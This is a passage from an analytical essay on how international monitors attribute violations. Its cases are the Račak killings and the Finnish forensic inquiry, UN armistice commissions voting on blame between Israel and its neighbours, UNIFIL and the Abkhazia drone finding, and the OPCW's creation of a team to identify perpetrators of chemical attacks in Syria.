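The OSCE asked the European Union for forensic help. The EU already had a Finnish team in Kosovo examining other alleged killings, under Helena Ranta, a forensic dentist at the University of Helsinki. A Pristina court authorised the team to work on Račak alongside Yugoslav and Belarusian pathologists. Its task was to establish who the dead were, how they had died and, as far as possible, in what circumstances, but not to find the killers.

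The Finns worked in poor conditions. They began on 22 January, a week after the deaths, when local pathologists had already finished 16 of the 40 autopsies. Nobody had sealed off the village, villagers had moved the bodies, and snow prevented a search of the scene on 30 January. Yugoslav investigators kept the bullets removed from the bodies.

On 17 March 1999 the team delivered 40 autopsy protocols and supporting material, about 1,428 pages without a summary. The public received a much shorter personal statement by Ranta, which journalists widely mistook for the report. In it, Ranta (1999) wrote that there were no indications that the dead were anything other than unarmed civilians. She wrote that their clothes carried no military insignia and were highly unlikely to have been changed, and that the 22 men from the gully had most likely died where the verifiers found them. She disagreed with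 the mission on one point, attributing the apparent mutilation mostly to stray dogs and other animals, or to the force of the bullets.

She also addressed the strongest Yugoslav evidence, a paraffin test that had shown gunpowder traces on 37 of the 40 bodies. An Interpol meeting had advised against the test in 1968 because it also reacts to other substances. The Finns examined their own samples with an electron microscope and found no gunshot residue.

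Her statement left open the most politically important questions. She wrote that autopsies could not show whether there had been a battle, and that "massacre" was a legal description outside her team's competence. She was less guarded at the press conference that day, where, according to The Irish Times' *Massacre a 'crime against humanity' in Kosovo*, she said "This is a crime against humanity, yes", but "the question of who did it is not answered here".

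Ranta wrote in 1999 that nobody had put pressure on the team. Bruxelles2's *Pressure on the forensic doctor of the Racak massacre in Kosovo* (2008) cited a Finnish newspaper's report that a senior official in Helsinki had allegedly asked her to withdraw comments whose wording on crimes against humanity he found too moderate. If the report is right, he was pressing her for a firmer accusation.

### What investigators and courts established later

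Ranta's team finally searched the gully in November 1999, after NATO troops had taken control of Kosovo. They used small shovels, spoons and metal detectors, as she told the Dutch journalist Petra de Koning (2001), in *The Bloodbath in Racak was a Massacre*. Ranta (2003), in *Statement of Dr. Helena Ranta*, told the tribunal that the bullets lay under and beside the places where the bodies had been, and that the team found no concentrations of them elsewhere in the 170-metre-long area it surveyed. Where one man had lain, the team found two teeth a few centimetres down, near several bullets. DNA from one tooth matched his body, so someone had shot him there, at short range.

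This evidence is hard to reconcile with a gun battle, but it does not identify the gunmen, since the cartridges came from two Yugoslav manufacturers and either side could have used them. Ranta declined to say who had fired because her team never had a mandate to decide that.

The tribunal made detailed findings on the Račak killings in 2011, when it convicted Vlastimir Đorđević, a senior Serbian police general, although the case mainly concerned crimes from March to June 1999. The judges found that the army and police had carried out a joint, planned operation in which at least 45 Kosovo Albanians died. The dead had been wearing civilian clothes, and most were over 50. The judges also found that Serbian denials of army involvement were false. They accepted the verifiers' testimony largely because written records and a video from 16 January supported it.

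The judges found that the police had staged the scene Marinković saw on 18 January, and that at least some of the bodies she saw were not the ones in the mission's video. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Ranta's work. She reported no sign of fabricated evidence, and her team matched material from the gully to a body from the Pristina morgue. The judges did not explain the discrepancy.

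On 31 July 2026 a court in Pristina opened a trial in absentia of 21 Serbs over the killing of 42 civilians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Kosovo war crimes trial opens against fugitive Serbs*. One of the accused is Goran Radosavljević, whom the tribunal had identified as the commander of special police in Štimlje on the morning of the killings. Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, still denies that there was a massacre. Telegrafi's *Dëshmia e William Walker në gjykatë për Masakrën e Reçakut* (2026) reports that Walker has given evidence in the case.

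### From Račak to the bombing

The Western powers summoned both sides to peace talks at Rambouillet in France, which began on 6 February 1999 and resumed in Paris in March. The Kosovo Albanians signed the proposed settlement, but Yugoslavia refused, mainly because it would have brought a NATO-led force into Kosovo. The OSCE withdrew the mission on 20 March, and NATO began bombing four days later.

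PBS's *Ambassador William Walker* credits Walker's frank statements with helping to bring about the talks and a more forceful American policy. The statements drew attention, but the killings would have become known without him, since journalists were in the village before he was. On the same day President Clinton (1999), in *Statement on the Situation in Kosovo*, blamed Serb security forces and said the killings broke promises made to NATO. Human Rights Watch interviewed 14 witnesses of its own and concluded that police had summarily executed at least 23 people.

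The threat of air strikes dated from October, and before Račak the KLA was already ambushing patrols and the army had moved heavy weapons into the hills. Walker's statement probably made Western governments act faster and made it harder for them to treat the killings as one more disputed clash, but it cannot explain why the talks failed.

### Did Walker go too far?

Some of the accusations against Walker are easy to answer. IWPR's *Firestorm After Racak* reported at the time that Yugoslav officials complained he had entered Račak "without a license", but the agreement they had signed let him go anywhere. The World Socialist Web Site's *The Milosevic Trial* (2002) went further and cast him as a provocateur, which conflicts with the tribunal's findings.

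A better criticism is that Walker spoke too soon and said too much. He had seen the bodies for a few hours at most, before any autopsy. "Crime against humanity" is a legal category that normally requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which nobody could establish from one village in an afternoon. Ranta's examination later cast doubt on his mission's charge of mutilation. In the part of his statement that the mission published, he did not mention the murdered policemen or the KLA's presence in Račak, although the special report covers both. Under the agreement, he was also supposed to report to governments, but he spoke to the press first.

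But Walker's evidence on the central point was good. His verifiers had watched the army and the police attack the village and had seen nobody shoot back. Residents had reported the arrests on the evening of the 15th, before anyone found the bodies. The monitors at Volnovakha, by contrast, had only craters as evidence. Balkan Witness' *The Kosovo Verification Mission* quotes Walker's later recollection that the evidence of deliberate execution was "overwhelming".

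Walker's defenders argue that silence would have left Belgrade's account unchallenged, and the staged scene of 18 January strengthens their argument. By then, the official story was that police had killed several dozen uniformed terrorists. The tribunal's judges rejected it because the verifiers had counted, filmed and written down what they saw on 16 January, which they could have done without Walker accusing anyone. The episode therefore makes a stronger case for publishing evidence quickly than for naming the perpetrator within hours.

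Walker could have told the press that his staff had watched the security forces attack Račak, that 45 people in civilian clothes were dead, and that villagers had seen the police take some of the men away. He could have left the legal label to the tribunal he was already asking for. Belgrade would probably have tried to expel him for that too, since it mainly objected to anyone but the Yugoslav state establishing the facts.

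## UN truce supervision: from voting on blame to reporting incidents

William Walker decided on his own, with journalists around him, to accuse a government. Fifty years earlier, the United Nations had helped set up a system in which the accused government took part in the decision. Between February and July 1949, Israel signed armistice agreements with Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Syria that ended its first war with its Arab neighbours but left territorial claims for a later peace. Each agreement created a Mixed Armistice Commission, where officers from the two sides sat under a UN chairman, heard complaints and voted on who had broken the rules.

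### A chairman with the deciding vote

The armistice agreement between Israel and Jordan, printed in the United Nations' *Cablegram dated 3 April 1949 from the Acting Mediator to the Secretary-General* (1949), gave each side three seats on a commission of seven. The chairman was the chief of staff of the UN Truce Supervision Organization, or an officer he appointed. The organisation, a corps of unarmed military observers, never had more than 65 members between the armistice and the 1956 war, according to Theobald's doctoral thesis on its early years, *Watching the War and Keeping the Peace* (2009).

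The commission was supposed to decide unanimously where it could, and otherwise by a majority of the members present and voting. It was sometimes unanimous. In January 1952 armed Israelis blew up houses at Beit Jala, near Bethlehem, killing six Jordanians, and the Israeli delegates supported a resolution that called the attack a serious breach. More often the two delegations voted on opposite sides and the chairman's vote decided. The commission consisted only of the two parties' delegates and one UN officer, unlike the board of governments that votes on breaches of nuclear safeguards.

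The Mixed Armistice Commission's resolutions named the offender. A typical one, from September 1954, "condemns Egypt for the above act" and calls on the Egyptian authorities to prevent further acts, as quoted in COJS's *September 13, 1954 The Mixed Armistice Commission*.

The wording of the agreements made this much easier than it would have been in Ukraine. Article III of the agreement with Jordan barred each side's forces, including irregulars, from hostile acts and from crossing the line. It also barred any hostile act "from territory controlled by one of the parties", whoever committed it. Under that second rule, a statement of where an attack came from was enough to establish a breach by a named government. The monitors at Volnovakha knew which direction the rockets came from and who held the land there. If the separatists had been bound by a similar clause, those two facts might have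 been enough for a finding.

The Egyptian-Israeli commission reasoned in a similar way. After a mine damaged an Israeli truck in October 1952, it condemned the laying of the mine by persons from Egyptian-controlled territory, without establishing who they were, and called on Egypt to exercise stricter control. William Riley, an American general and the first chief of staff under the armistice, recorded in *Report on the Decisions Made by the Mixed Armistice Commissions* (1952) that Egypt appealed to a special committee. Ten earlier appeals were already waiting because the two sides had never agreed on a date for the committee to meet.

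The chairmen avoided assigning blame where the armistice agreement gave no rule. In October 1953 Egypt asked its commission to condemn a new Israeli settlement in a demilitarised zone at El Auja, in the Negev desert. The chairman voted to condemn the presence of armed Israeli forces there, which the agreement prohibited. He abstained on the settlement itself because the agreement did not specifically cover civilian activity in the zone, and that resolution failed.

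### Qibya, 15 October 1953

The best-documented case is a night raid on Qibya, a Jordanian-held village of about 1,500 people. General Vagn Bennike, Riley's Danish successor, described it to the Security Council two weeks later, in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *The Palestine question* (1953).

Jordan complained that Israeli soldiers had been in the village from 9.30 in the evening until 4.30 in the morning. A UN team left Jerusalem at about 6.30, and Commander E. H. Hutchison of the US Navy, the commission's acting chairman, followed the same morning. He found between 30 and 40 buildings demolished, including the school and police station. Villagers had dug out 27 bodies by the time he left. Bullet holes around the doorways suggested that the attackers had forced people to stay inside while blowing up the houses.

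The commission met that afternoon. Jordan's delegation proposed a resolution stating that about half a battalion of the Israeli regular army had crossed the line and killed 42 people in cold blood, in breach of Article III. It passed by a majority, with Israel voting against.

Bennike then asked Hutchison to explain his vote in writing. Witnesses had described Israelis in uniform, but Hutchison argued mainly from the attackers' equipment and methods. They had used 81-millimetre mortars, which were standard Israeli army weapons, and bangalore torpedoes, long explosive tubes that soldiers push under barbed wire. A demolition expert among the observers estimated that the attackers had set at least 70 charges. Hutchison thought that nobody could have done this in the dark without military training, and that no group of 250 to 300 men could have crossed the Israeli side of the line undetected,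 because the army guarded it. Bennike found the technical arguments convincing.

None of this was direct proof of who gave the order, and the chairman had voted for a text written by the accuser on the day of the raid. But his conclusion was right. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, blamed settlers from the border area, but historians have since established that the army carried out the raid under Ariel Sharon, then a young major. In November 1953 the Security Council censured Israel for the raid, and no permanent member vetoed the resolution.

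Hutchison inferred responsibility partly from control of the ground, as the OSCE's monitors could have done in Ukraine. He also had more evidence than they did, because his observers reached the village within hours and could question survivors and collect the tails of mortar shells. That evidence was on the Jordanian side of the line, and Jordan, as the victim, wanted the observers to find it.

### What the condemnations added up to

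Bennike gave the Council the commission's own statistics for Israel and Jordan from 1 January to 15 October 1953. They are more reliable than the totals either government circulated, though the commission could count only incidents that someone had complained about.

| | Israel's complaints against Jordan | Jordan's complaints against Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints lodged | 178 | 167 |
| Complaints discussed | 171 | 161 |
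| Condemnations that resulted | 20 | 21 |
| Deaths alleged on the complaining side | 32 | 86 |
| Such deaths verified in condemnations | 10 | 55 |

About one in eight of the complaints discussed ended in a condemnation. The parties withdrew the others or settled them without a vote, or the vote was indecisive. Israel and Jordan were condemned almost equally often, but the condemnations of Israel covered more than five times as many deaths. Israel mostly complained about armed bands and thieves crossing the line, often a few at a time, while Jordan complained most often about firing across the line and crossings by military units.

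The count for 1952 was less even, with 19 condemnations of Jordan and 12 of Israel. The commission also disposed of 191 Israeli complaints about people crossing the line with a single resolution, which described such crossings as inconsistent with the agreement. Bennike warned in his statistics that nobody had investigated these cases and that the commission had passed the resolution to clear an overloaded agenda. Adding the 191 to the 19 would therefore give a meaningless total. A similar caution probably applies to *U.N. Commission Finds Jordan Guilty of 59 Armistice Violations*, an undated Jewish Telegraphic Agency report of a single meeting that dealt with 78 Israeli complaints and found one violation by Israel.

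In September 1952, after ten months without a formal meeting, the commission on the Egyptian front had a backlog of 324 complaints. The delegates agreed unanimously to treat them all as dealt with and file them.

Governments still used the numbers as propaganda. In March 1955, after an Israeli raid on Gaza, Israel's ambassador Abba Eban told the Security Council that the commission had condemned Egypt 40 times. COJS's *March 17, 1955 General Burns* takes this figure from an Israeli government publication, so it comes from a party to the conflict. The same list includes 1,006 incursions from Egyptian territory that Israeli police had recorded.

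General E. L. M. Burns, the Canadian who replaced Bennike in 1954, had just reported to the Council, counting 99 Israeli complaints and 36 Egyptian ones over four months. These were counts of accusations, and a government could raise its total by complaining more. An Israeli spokesman nevertheless said they confirmed that Egypt committed far more violations, according to JTA's *U. N. Truce Chief Says Egypt Chiefly Responsible for Gaza Tension* (1955). Burns had also said that the casualties before the raid reflected "comparative tranquility", which did not help Israel's case, but he sharply criticised Egypt for failing to show that it punished infiltrators.

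### Whose shot came first

The commissions were weakest when both sides had fired. On 30 June 1954 shooting broke out along the line dividing Jerusalem and continued intermittently for three days, killing nine people and wounding 52. Bennike heard the early shots himself. His observers interviewed witnesses on both sides, and he then chaired three meetings lasting about 12 hours, which he described in the United Nations' *Report dated 1 August 1954 by the Chief of Staff* (1954).

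Each delegation used the same UN reports to argue that the other side had planned the attack. Israel's delegate pointed out that eight Israelis had been hit on the first evening before any Jordanian was. Bennike attributed this to the layout of the city, since the Israeli side had open streets near the line while the Old City had stone roofs and a high wall. He also thought a planned attack would have opened with heavy fire along the whole front, whereas the shooting had begun with a few rifle shots, followed by a lull.

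He concluded that nobody could establish who had fired first. He asked the delegates to focus on preventing a repeat, through better supervision of the frontier guards and a commitment not to return fire. They insisted on voting. He abstained on both drafts, and neither passed.

Other chairmen voted for both sides' resolutions. JTA's *Armistice Commission Cites Israel, Jordan for Border Violations* (1951) reports that in October 1951 the Belgian chairman supported each side's resolution against the other over an attack on Israeli soldiers and the Israeli reprisal that followed. JTA's *U.N. Commission Rebukes Both Israel, Jordan for Jerusalem Shootings* reports that after another exchange of fire in Jerusalem, a chairman said it was impossible to tell who had started it and then voted to censure both. The Israeli draft he supported nonetheless included the claim that Jordanian positions had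 opened fire.

Condemning both sides was legally defensible, because the agreement prohibited firing across the line and both had done it. But it did not establish who had started the shooting and who had fired in self-defense, which the two governments most wanted to know.

Burns stated this limit after a clash between patrols on the Jordanian border killed an Israeli soldier and wounded three Jordanian guardsmen. The commission held Israel responsible for an act of aggression. Its chairman, who had voted for the resolution, then conceded that the Israeli patrol seemed to have had no aggressive intent. Israel's delegate accused the commission of avoiding the real question of responsibility. Burns replied that in most cases the commission could decide only whether there had been a violation and by whom, and that it could not determine whose shot had led to an exchange of fire. JTA's undated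 account only paraphrases his reply, but the paraphrase agrees with Bennike's reasoning over Jerusalem.

The clash also shows a risk of letting the parties draft the verdicts. The chairman had to vote on the text before him, even though "aggression" was a stronger word than he thought the facts supported. A body that writes its own findings can at least choose words that match its evidence.

### Walkouts and the refusal of 1956

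The parties put pressure on the commissions well before 1956. In June 1952 UN observers wanted to inspect a barrel in an Israeli supply convoy that seemed to contain something other than the fuel oil listed on its papers. Armed Israeli military police occupied the commission's offices for nearly three weeks to stop them. Riley eventually inspected the barrel, confirmed the suspicion and gave it back. Jordan's delegates refused to enter the building while the police were there, and for almost three months the few meetings took place outdoors in no man's land. That August Israel began boycotting meetings until Jordan returned two captured soldiers.

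Israel also objected when a chairman declined to take sides. In April 1953 the evidence about a fatal clash at Wadi Fukin conflicted, and the chairman abstained. Israel's delegates then refused to vote, and the officer in charge of them said he saw no useful purpose in the commission's work.

Verdicts also affected relations with the two sides. Theobald writes that the Arab states came to see Bennike as fair largely because most decisions in his time went against Israel, and that the Israelis worked to undermine him. The UN replaced him after 14 months in the post.

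The final breakdown began on 23 September 1956, when shots from a Jordanian position killed four people and wounded 16 in a group visiting an archaeological dig at Ramat Rachel, south of Jerusalem. Jordan said a soldier had suffered a mental breakdown and offered to let a neutral psychiatrist examine him, but Israel refused. Israel's draft resolution described an unprovoked attack from an army position and deplored Jordan's attempt to mislead the commission with the story of the insane soldier. The chairman saw no proof that more than one weapon had been fired and said he would vote for Jordan's version of the first paragraph. The Israeli delegation walked out.

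*Report to the Secretary-General by the Chief of Staff* (Burns, 1956) records the votes that followed. The commission adopted Jordan's version of the events. It then voted on Israel's paragraph, which called the shooting a most serious breach by Jordan. The chairman voted for the paragraph and two Jordanian delegates voted against it, so it failed. It would have passed if Israel's two delegates had stayed and voted for it.

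Two days later Israel's foreign ministry announced that it saw "no useful purpose in the continuation of routine examination of incidents" and complained that the UN observers had failed to distinguish attacker from attacked. On 4 October the commission met without Israel, as a majority of members was enough for a quorum. It condemned an Israeli army attack on the area of the Jordanian village of Husan as unprovoked. Golda Meir, the foreign minister, took this to mean that the murder of Israelis by Jordanians did not count as provocation. Burns answered that the Israeli troops had not been acting in self-defence, and that earlier incidents did not entitle anyone to attack.

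On the day of that vote, gunmen killed five Israelis on the road between Sdom and Beersheba. Israel blamed infiltrators from Jordan but would not let UN observers investigate, and the commission's rules barred them from working on Israeli territory without its agreement. Burns wrote that from then on the commission could investigate only Jordan's complaints. Israel would investigate incidents on its own side through inquiries "not subject to check or confirmation by any disinterested observers", and send its army across the line based on the findings. On 9 October two more Israelis were killed near Even Yehuda. Israeli forces attacked the Jordanian town of Qalqilya the following night, and by the end of the month Israel was at war with Egypt.

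Naming violators does not fully explain the commissions' collapse. Israel's stated grievance was that the UN did not blame the Arab states enough, and Jordan had staged its own walkout in July 1956 over an ambush in the Negev. Voting on blame seems to have done the most damage by turning each incident into a case to be won. Bennike quoted Riley's complaint that delegates behaved like lawyers in court. Both generals preferred the regular meetings of local Israeli and Jordanian commanders, who returned stolen flocks and resolved minor incidents on the spot. Between January and May 1952 these meetings settled most complaints. They did not prevent the major raids, which governments had ordered.

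Theobald goes further and concludes that the observers were most useful as a channel between enemies who had no other consistent way to talk. The evidence from 1952 and 1953 partly supports him, although the observers also gave the world a trustworthy account of Qibya.

### What UN observers report in Lebanon

UN observers stayed in the region after the commissions lost their purpose, but nobody votes on their findings any more. The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), which the Security Council created in 1978 after an Israeli invasion, does most of the reporting on the border between Israel and Lebanon. After the 2006 war between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, UNIFIL had to monitor violations of Resolution 1701, which ended the fighting. It tells the press what its peacekeepers have seen, and the Secretary-General reports to the Council.

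UNIFIL names violators in some incidents and not in others. In November 2026 its spokesperson, Kandice Ardiel, said that peacekeepers were observing daily violations by Israeli forces across southern Lebanon, according to Global Issues' *Lebanon* (2026), which carries a UN News report. She was referring to airstrikes, artillery fire, demolitions, and the building of military positions and roads. On 10 November UNIFIL reported that one of its patrols had come under fire near the village of Wadi Jilu. The peacekeepers fired back and the shooting stopped. UNIFIL did not say who had attacked them, and it asked the Lebanese government to investigate.

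The difference need not be political. Israel occupies parts of southern Lebanon and is the only party there with an air force and with crews building roads for its own army, so anyone who sees these things knows who is responsible. Gunmen shooting from cover are harder to identify. In October 2024 UNIFIL reported that an Israeli tank had fired at an observation tower at its headquarters and injured two peacekeepers. When a rocket hit the same headquarters later that month, UNIFIL said it had come from the north and that Hezbollah or an affiliated group had probably fired it. UNIFIL thus gave the rocket's origin and then named a likely perpetrator, which the monitors at Mariupol stopped short of doing.

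The effect is still lopsided because nearly every report names a regular army that commits open violations, but reports often name no one for an armed group's covert ones. A reader who counted only the attributed violations would misjudge the conflict. Israel's main complaint about UNIFIL reflects this imbalance. It calls the mission a failure, citing Hezbollah's military build-up over the years. UNIFIL's commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, says that his job is to support the Lebanese army and that disarming Hezbollah is not part of his mandate. ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes both statements.

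In 2025, under pressure from the United States and Israel, the Security Council voted to end UNIFIL's mandate on 31 December 2026. Its 7,500 peacekeepers are to begin leaving the next day. Lebanon wanted them to stay and has been pressing for another force with a UN mandate, according to Kossaify's *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission* (2026). In a statement reported on 20 November, all 15 Council members reaffirmed their support for UNIFIL. Asked by reporters whether that support went beyond the end of the year, the Council's president replied, "I will not comment on that", according to Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026). In late November there was still no plan for what would follow.

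UNIFIL kept naming Israel in its reports even though it needed the consent of the United States, which has a veto and is Israel's closest ally. The reports cannot have pleased either government. But Israel publicly criticizes the mission for what it failed to prevent, and could have made the same criticism if UNIFIL had named it less often.

### The drone over Abkhazia

The UN Observer Mission in Georgia went further in one case and named a permanent member of the Security Council. About 130 unarmed observers were monitoring the ceasefire that Georgia and the breakaway region of Abkhazia signed in Moscow in 1994. Russian peacekeepers patrolled the same area. The UN observers' mandate was to investigate reported ceasefire violations and try to resolve them, a broader task than the OSCE later had in Ukraine.

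On 20 April 2008 a fighter jet shot down a Georgian reconnaissance drone over Abkhazia. Georgia accused Russia, which denied it, and the Abkhaz authorities said one of their own light jets had shot it down. The drone had transmitted video until the missile hit, and Georgia gave the UN mission the footage and radar records. The mission's investigators, with help from outside experts, judged the material authentic. The jet in the video had twin tail fins, like a MiG-29 or Su-27 and unlike the Abkhaz aircraft. Radar records showed it then turning north into Russian airspace. On 26 May the mission published its conclusion that, without compelling evidence to the contrary, the jet belonged to the Russian air force.

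The same report also found Georgia at fault, because flying reconnaissance drones over the conflict zone broke the ceasefire agreement. It treated the Russian attack as incompatible with that agreement, although Russia was officially a peacekeeper there and not a party to the conflict. Russia disputed the evidence.

The physical evidence was unusually good because a drone had filmed its attacker. But the mission depended on one of the parties for that evidence, as Hutchison had depended on Jordan for access to Qibya, so it had specialists check the recordings before it published anything. This took five weeks, whereas Walker had taken an afternoon.

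The mission closed 13 months later. On 15 June 2009 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have extended it for two weeks while the members negotiated. Ten members voted in favour and four abstained. Russia had fought a war with Georgia in August 2008 and recognised Abkhazia as an independent state. It would no longer accept a mandate that referred to earlier resolutions affirming Georgia's territorial integrity, and Western members would not drop the reference.

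The drone finding probably had little to do with Russia's veto. After the report came out, Russia voted to extend the mission in October 2008 and again in February 2009, when it could have ended the mission by refusing. The finding may have reduced Russia's goodwill towards the observers, but the war and the recognition of Abkhazia are enough to explain the veto.

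## The chemical weapons watchdog: how the power to attribute was created, vetoed and restored

Russia's veto of the UN mission in Georgia probably had little to do with the mission's report on the drone. In the autumn of 2017, however, Russia vetoed the renewal of another UN investigation three times in under four weeks in a dispute over attribution. The investigators had blamed Russia's ally, the Syrian government, for gas attacks on towns outside its control. Seven months after the last veto, other governments gave the task of attribution to an organisation in which no state has a veto.

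### An inspectorate whose members vote

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has 193 member states and oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans its members from making, holding or using such weapons. In 2018 the OPCW had about 450 staff, nearly half of them in verification, according to *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (Meier 2018), a paper for a German foreign policy institute. Its Technical Secretariat inspects sites and has samples analysed. The member states judge whether one of them has broken the convention, either in the 41-member Executive Council or in the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat. They normally decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the Conference can settle a matter of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

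Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an opposition-held area near Damascus. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, which was threatening air strikes. An international operation then removed and destroyed about 1,300 tons of Syrian chemical agents. The OPCW also had samples from the declared stockpile, including the main ingredient of Syrian sarin, and these later helped it identify a perpetrator.

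### The Fact-Finding Mission

Reports of gas attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons. Its inspectors did not say who was to blame. By June 2019 they had found that toxic chemicals had been used, or had likely been used, as weapons in at least 39 incidents.

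Because of this limit, the mission's reports were much like the OSCE's from Volnovakha. After an attack on the town of Ltamenah on 30 March 2017, witnesses told the mission they had heard an aircraft and then heard its bombs hit. The mission concluded that sarin was "more than likely" the weapon. It did not say whose aircraft it was, although the rebels in the area had none.

### A joint investigation with a mandate to name

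In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a second body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. Its task was to identify, as far as feasible, the "individuals, entities, groups, or governments" that had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted for this wording, which is far more explicit than anything in the ceasefire monitors' mandates.

The mechanism graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, and needed at least sufficient evidence to make a finding. It attributed six incidents. It held Syrian government forces responsible for attacks at Talmenes in April 2014 and at Sarmin and Qmenas in March 2015, and the Syrian state responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed around 100 people. It held the Islamic State responsible for using mustard gas at Marea in August 2015 and at Umm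 Hawsh in September 2016.

Russia, Syria and Iran called the mechanism biased, though Russia readily pointed out that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons. The findings also had few consequences in the Security Council. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions against Syrians and Syrian organisations, which the Council's Western members had proposed in response to the first three findings against the government.

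The mechanism's mandate was due to expire in November 2017. Russia vetoed a one-year renewal on 24 October, two days before the investigators delivered their report on Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a 30-day extension the next day. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes the November veto as a response to the Khan Shaykhun report. That report cannot fully explain Russia's opposition, since the first veto came before it, but the mechanism had already blamed Damascus three times by then.

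Russia's stated objections were about method. It complained, for example, that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. It also proposed an investigative body whose mandate would extend beyond Syria, which Western governments did not support. Even so, the vetoes are the strongest evidence so far that a body can lose its mandate for naming a violator. In 2024, Russia also vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on North Korean sanctions.

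### The vote of 27 June 2018

France responded in January 2018 by launching a partnership of states against impunity for chemical weapons use. In March someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, and in April gas killed dozens of people at Douma, near Damascus. On 29 May the United Kingdom requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference, a request that needed the support of at least a third of the members. The UK circulated a draft decision in June and rewrote it substantially after consulting other states.

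Russia, Iran and Syria tried to delay the session with points of procedure. Thirty other states sponsored the British draft, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The members voted down five amendments and adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. Burundi then withdrew a rival draft. The OPCW does not count abstentions as votes, so the British draft received 77 per cent. If abstentions had counted, it would have received 62 per cent and failed. Meier writes that the organisation had never before made such a radical change to its procedures by majority vote.

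The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructs the Secretariat, in its tenth paragraph, to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat is to do this by reporting everything potentially relevant to the origin of the weapons. The instruction covers cases where the Fact-Finding Mission has found that use occurred or was likely and the joint mechanism has not already reported.

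### Could the members create this power?

Russia argued that the decision was unlawful. It said that the convention gives the Secretariat technical work and leaves the Security Council to assign responsibility for attacks, and that members could add a new function only by amending the treaty. The argument is serious but also convenient, because an amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so on Russia's reading Syria could have blocked any investigation into itself.

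The Secretariat set out the reply in the first report of the team that the decision created, published on 8 April 2020 (OPCW, 2020). Article VIII of the convention lets the Conference decide any matter related to the treaty, makes it responsible for reviewing compliance, and requires the Secretariat to carry out the functions the Conference delegates to it. The convention's annex on verification already calls for inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons.

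The reply is convincing on delegation, since the text of Article VIII is broad. It is weaker on the word "origin", because knowing which stockpile a weapon came from does not establish who used it. The decision addressed this problem by ordering the Secretariat to identify perpetrators using information on origin. The team then read "perpetrators" to include anyone directly or indirectly involved, a reading it took from the joint mechanism's mandate.

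It also left the final judgment to the member states, which answers part of Russia's objection. No court has ruled on the dispute, but in practice the members settled it in November 2018 by adopting a budget that funded the work.

Meier supported the decision but saw a risk in it. The OPCW had kept fact-finding apart from political judgment, and its staff would now come closer to making such judgments. Governments had already put the inspectors under pressure. In 2002 the United States forced out the first Director-General, José Bustani, because it feared that his inspectors' work would weaken the case for invading Iraq.

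### How the team chose its first cases

The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It started from the 39 incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and left out the six that the joint mechanism had attributed. It put nine of the remaining 33 on a priority list, preferring cases with many casualties and good existing evidence. The OPCW (2019) published the list in a note to its Executive Council.

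It began with three attacks on Ltamenah, a rebel-held town north-west of the city of Hama, on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017. All three happened within a week, a few days before the Khan Shaykhun attack, so evidence from one could be checked against the others.

The Syrian government refused to recognise the team or let it into the country. The investigators interviewed 20 people, received help from 16 states and used the joint mechanism's archive. They also had samples and bomb fragments that the Fact-Finding Mission had collected. They decided to draw no conclusion from Syria's refusal to cooperate.

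### Four explanations for Ltamenah

The team set out four possible explanations:

1. Somebody had brought chemical weapons to the site and released them there.
2. An aircraft had dropped them.
3. Somebody had launched or spread them in some other way.
4. No chemical attack had taken place, and somebody had added chemicals to the site of a conventional explosion so as to blame the other side.

Syria and its allies had long alleged the last of these. For each explanation, the team also asked whether the culprits had acted on orders or as a rogue unit.

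It then gathered evidence on six subjects: the military situation and the weather, the munition and its impact, the aircraft and its route, the victims' symptoms, the remnants on the ground, and the chemistry. Witnesses to the attack of 30 March, for example, said it happened at about six in the morning. A network of aircraft spotters had reported an Su-22 bomber taking off from the Shayrat airbase and striking near the town at about that time. Separate information indicated that an Su-22 left Shayrat at 5:36 and returned at 6:03, a flight time consistent with the distance and the aircraft's speed. Only the Syrian air force flew the Su-22 in that part of the war.

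Victims were shaking and had pinpoint pupils and trouble breathing, symptoms consistent with sarin. Specialists identified fragments from the crater as parts of an M4000, a chemical bomb that only Syria had built. The bomb mixes two ingredients to make sarin shortly before use.

The chemical evidence was the hardest to dispute. The team had laboratories make sarin from samples of the Syrian stockpile and compare the by-products with those found at Ltamenah, and the two sets correlated strongly. The team knew of no other state or group that made sarin in this way.

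### Ruling out a staged attack

A match with Syrian sarin would not exclude staging, because rebels might have stolen the sarin or collected contaminated scraps from an old test range. The team examined both possibilities. Syria had repeatedly said that its stockpile was always under its control, and that it had destroyed its M4000 bombs or used them up as conventional weapons by November 2013. Syria made these statements to clear itself, but they also undercut the theory that somebody else had obtained the weapons. The team found only one range where Syria had tested sarin weapons before it joined the convention, and according to the team's information, none of the M4000 bombs tested there had contained sarin.

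The fragments gave further evidence. Technicians had difficulty opening two intact filling plugs from the bomb, which had traces of sarin production inside. A piece of the mixing mechanism still contained the kind of grease needed to lubricate it. A forger would have had to think of all these details and then not publicise the attack of 24 March.

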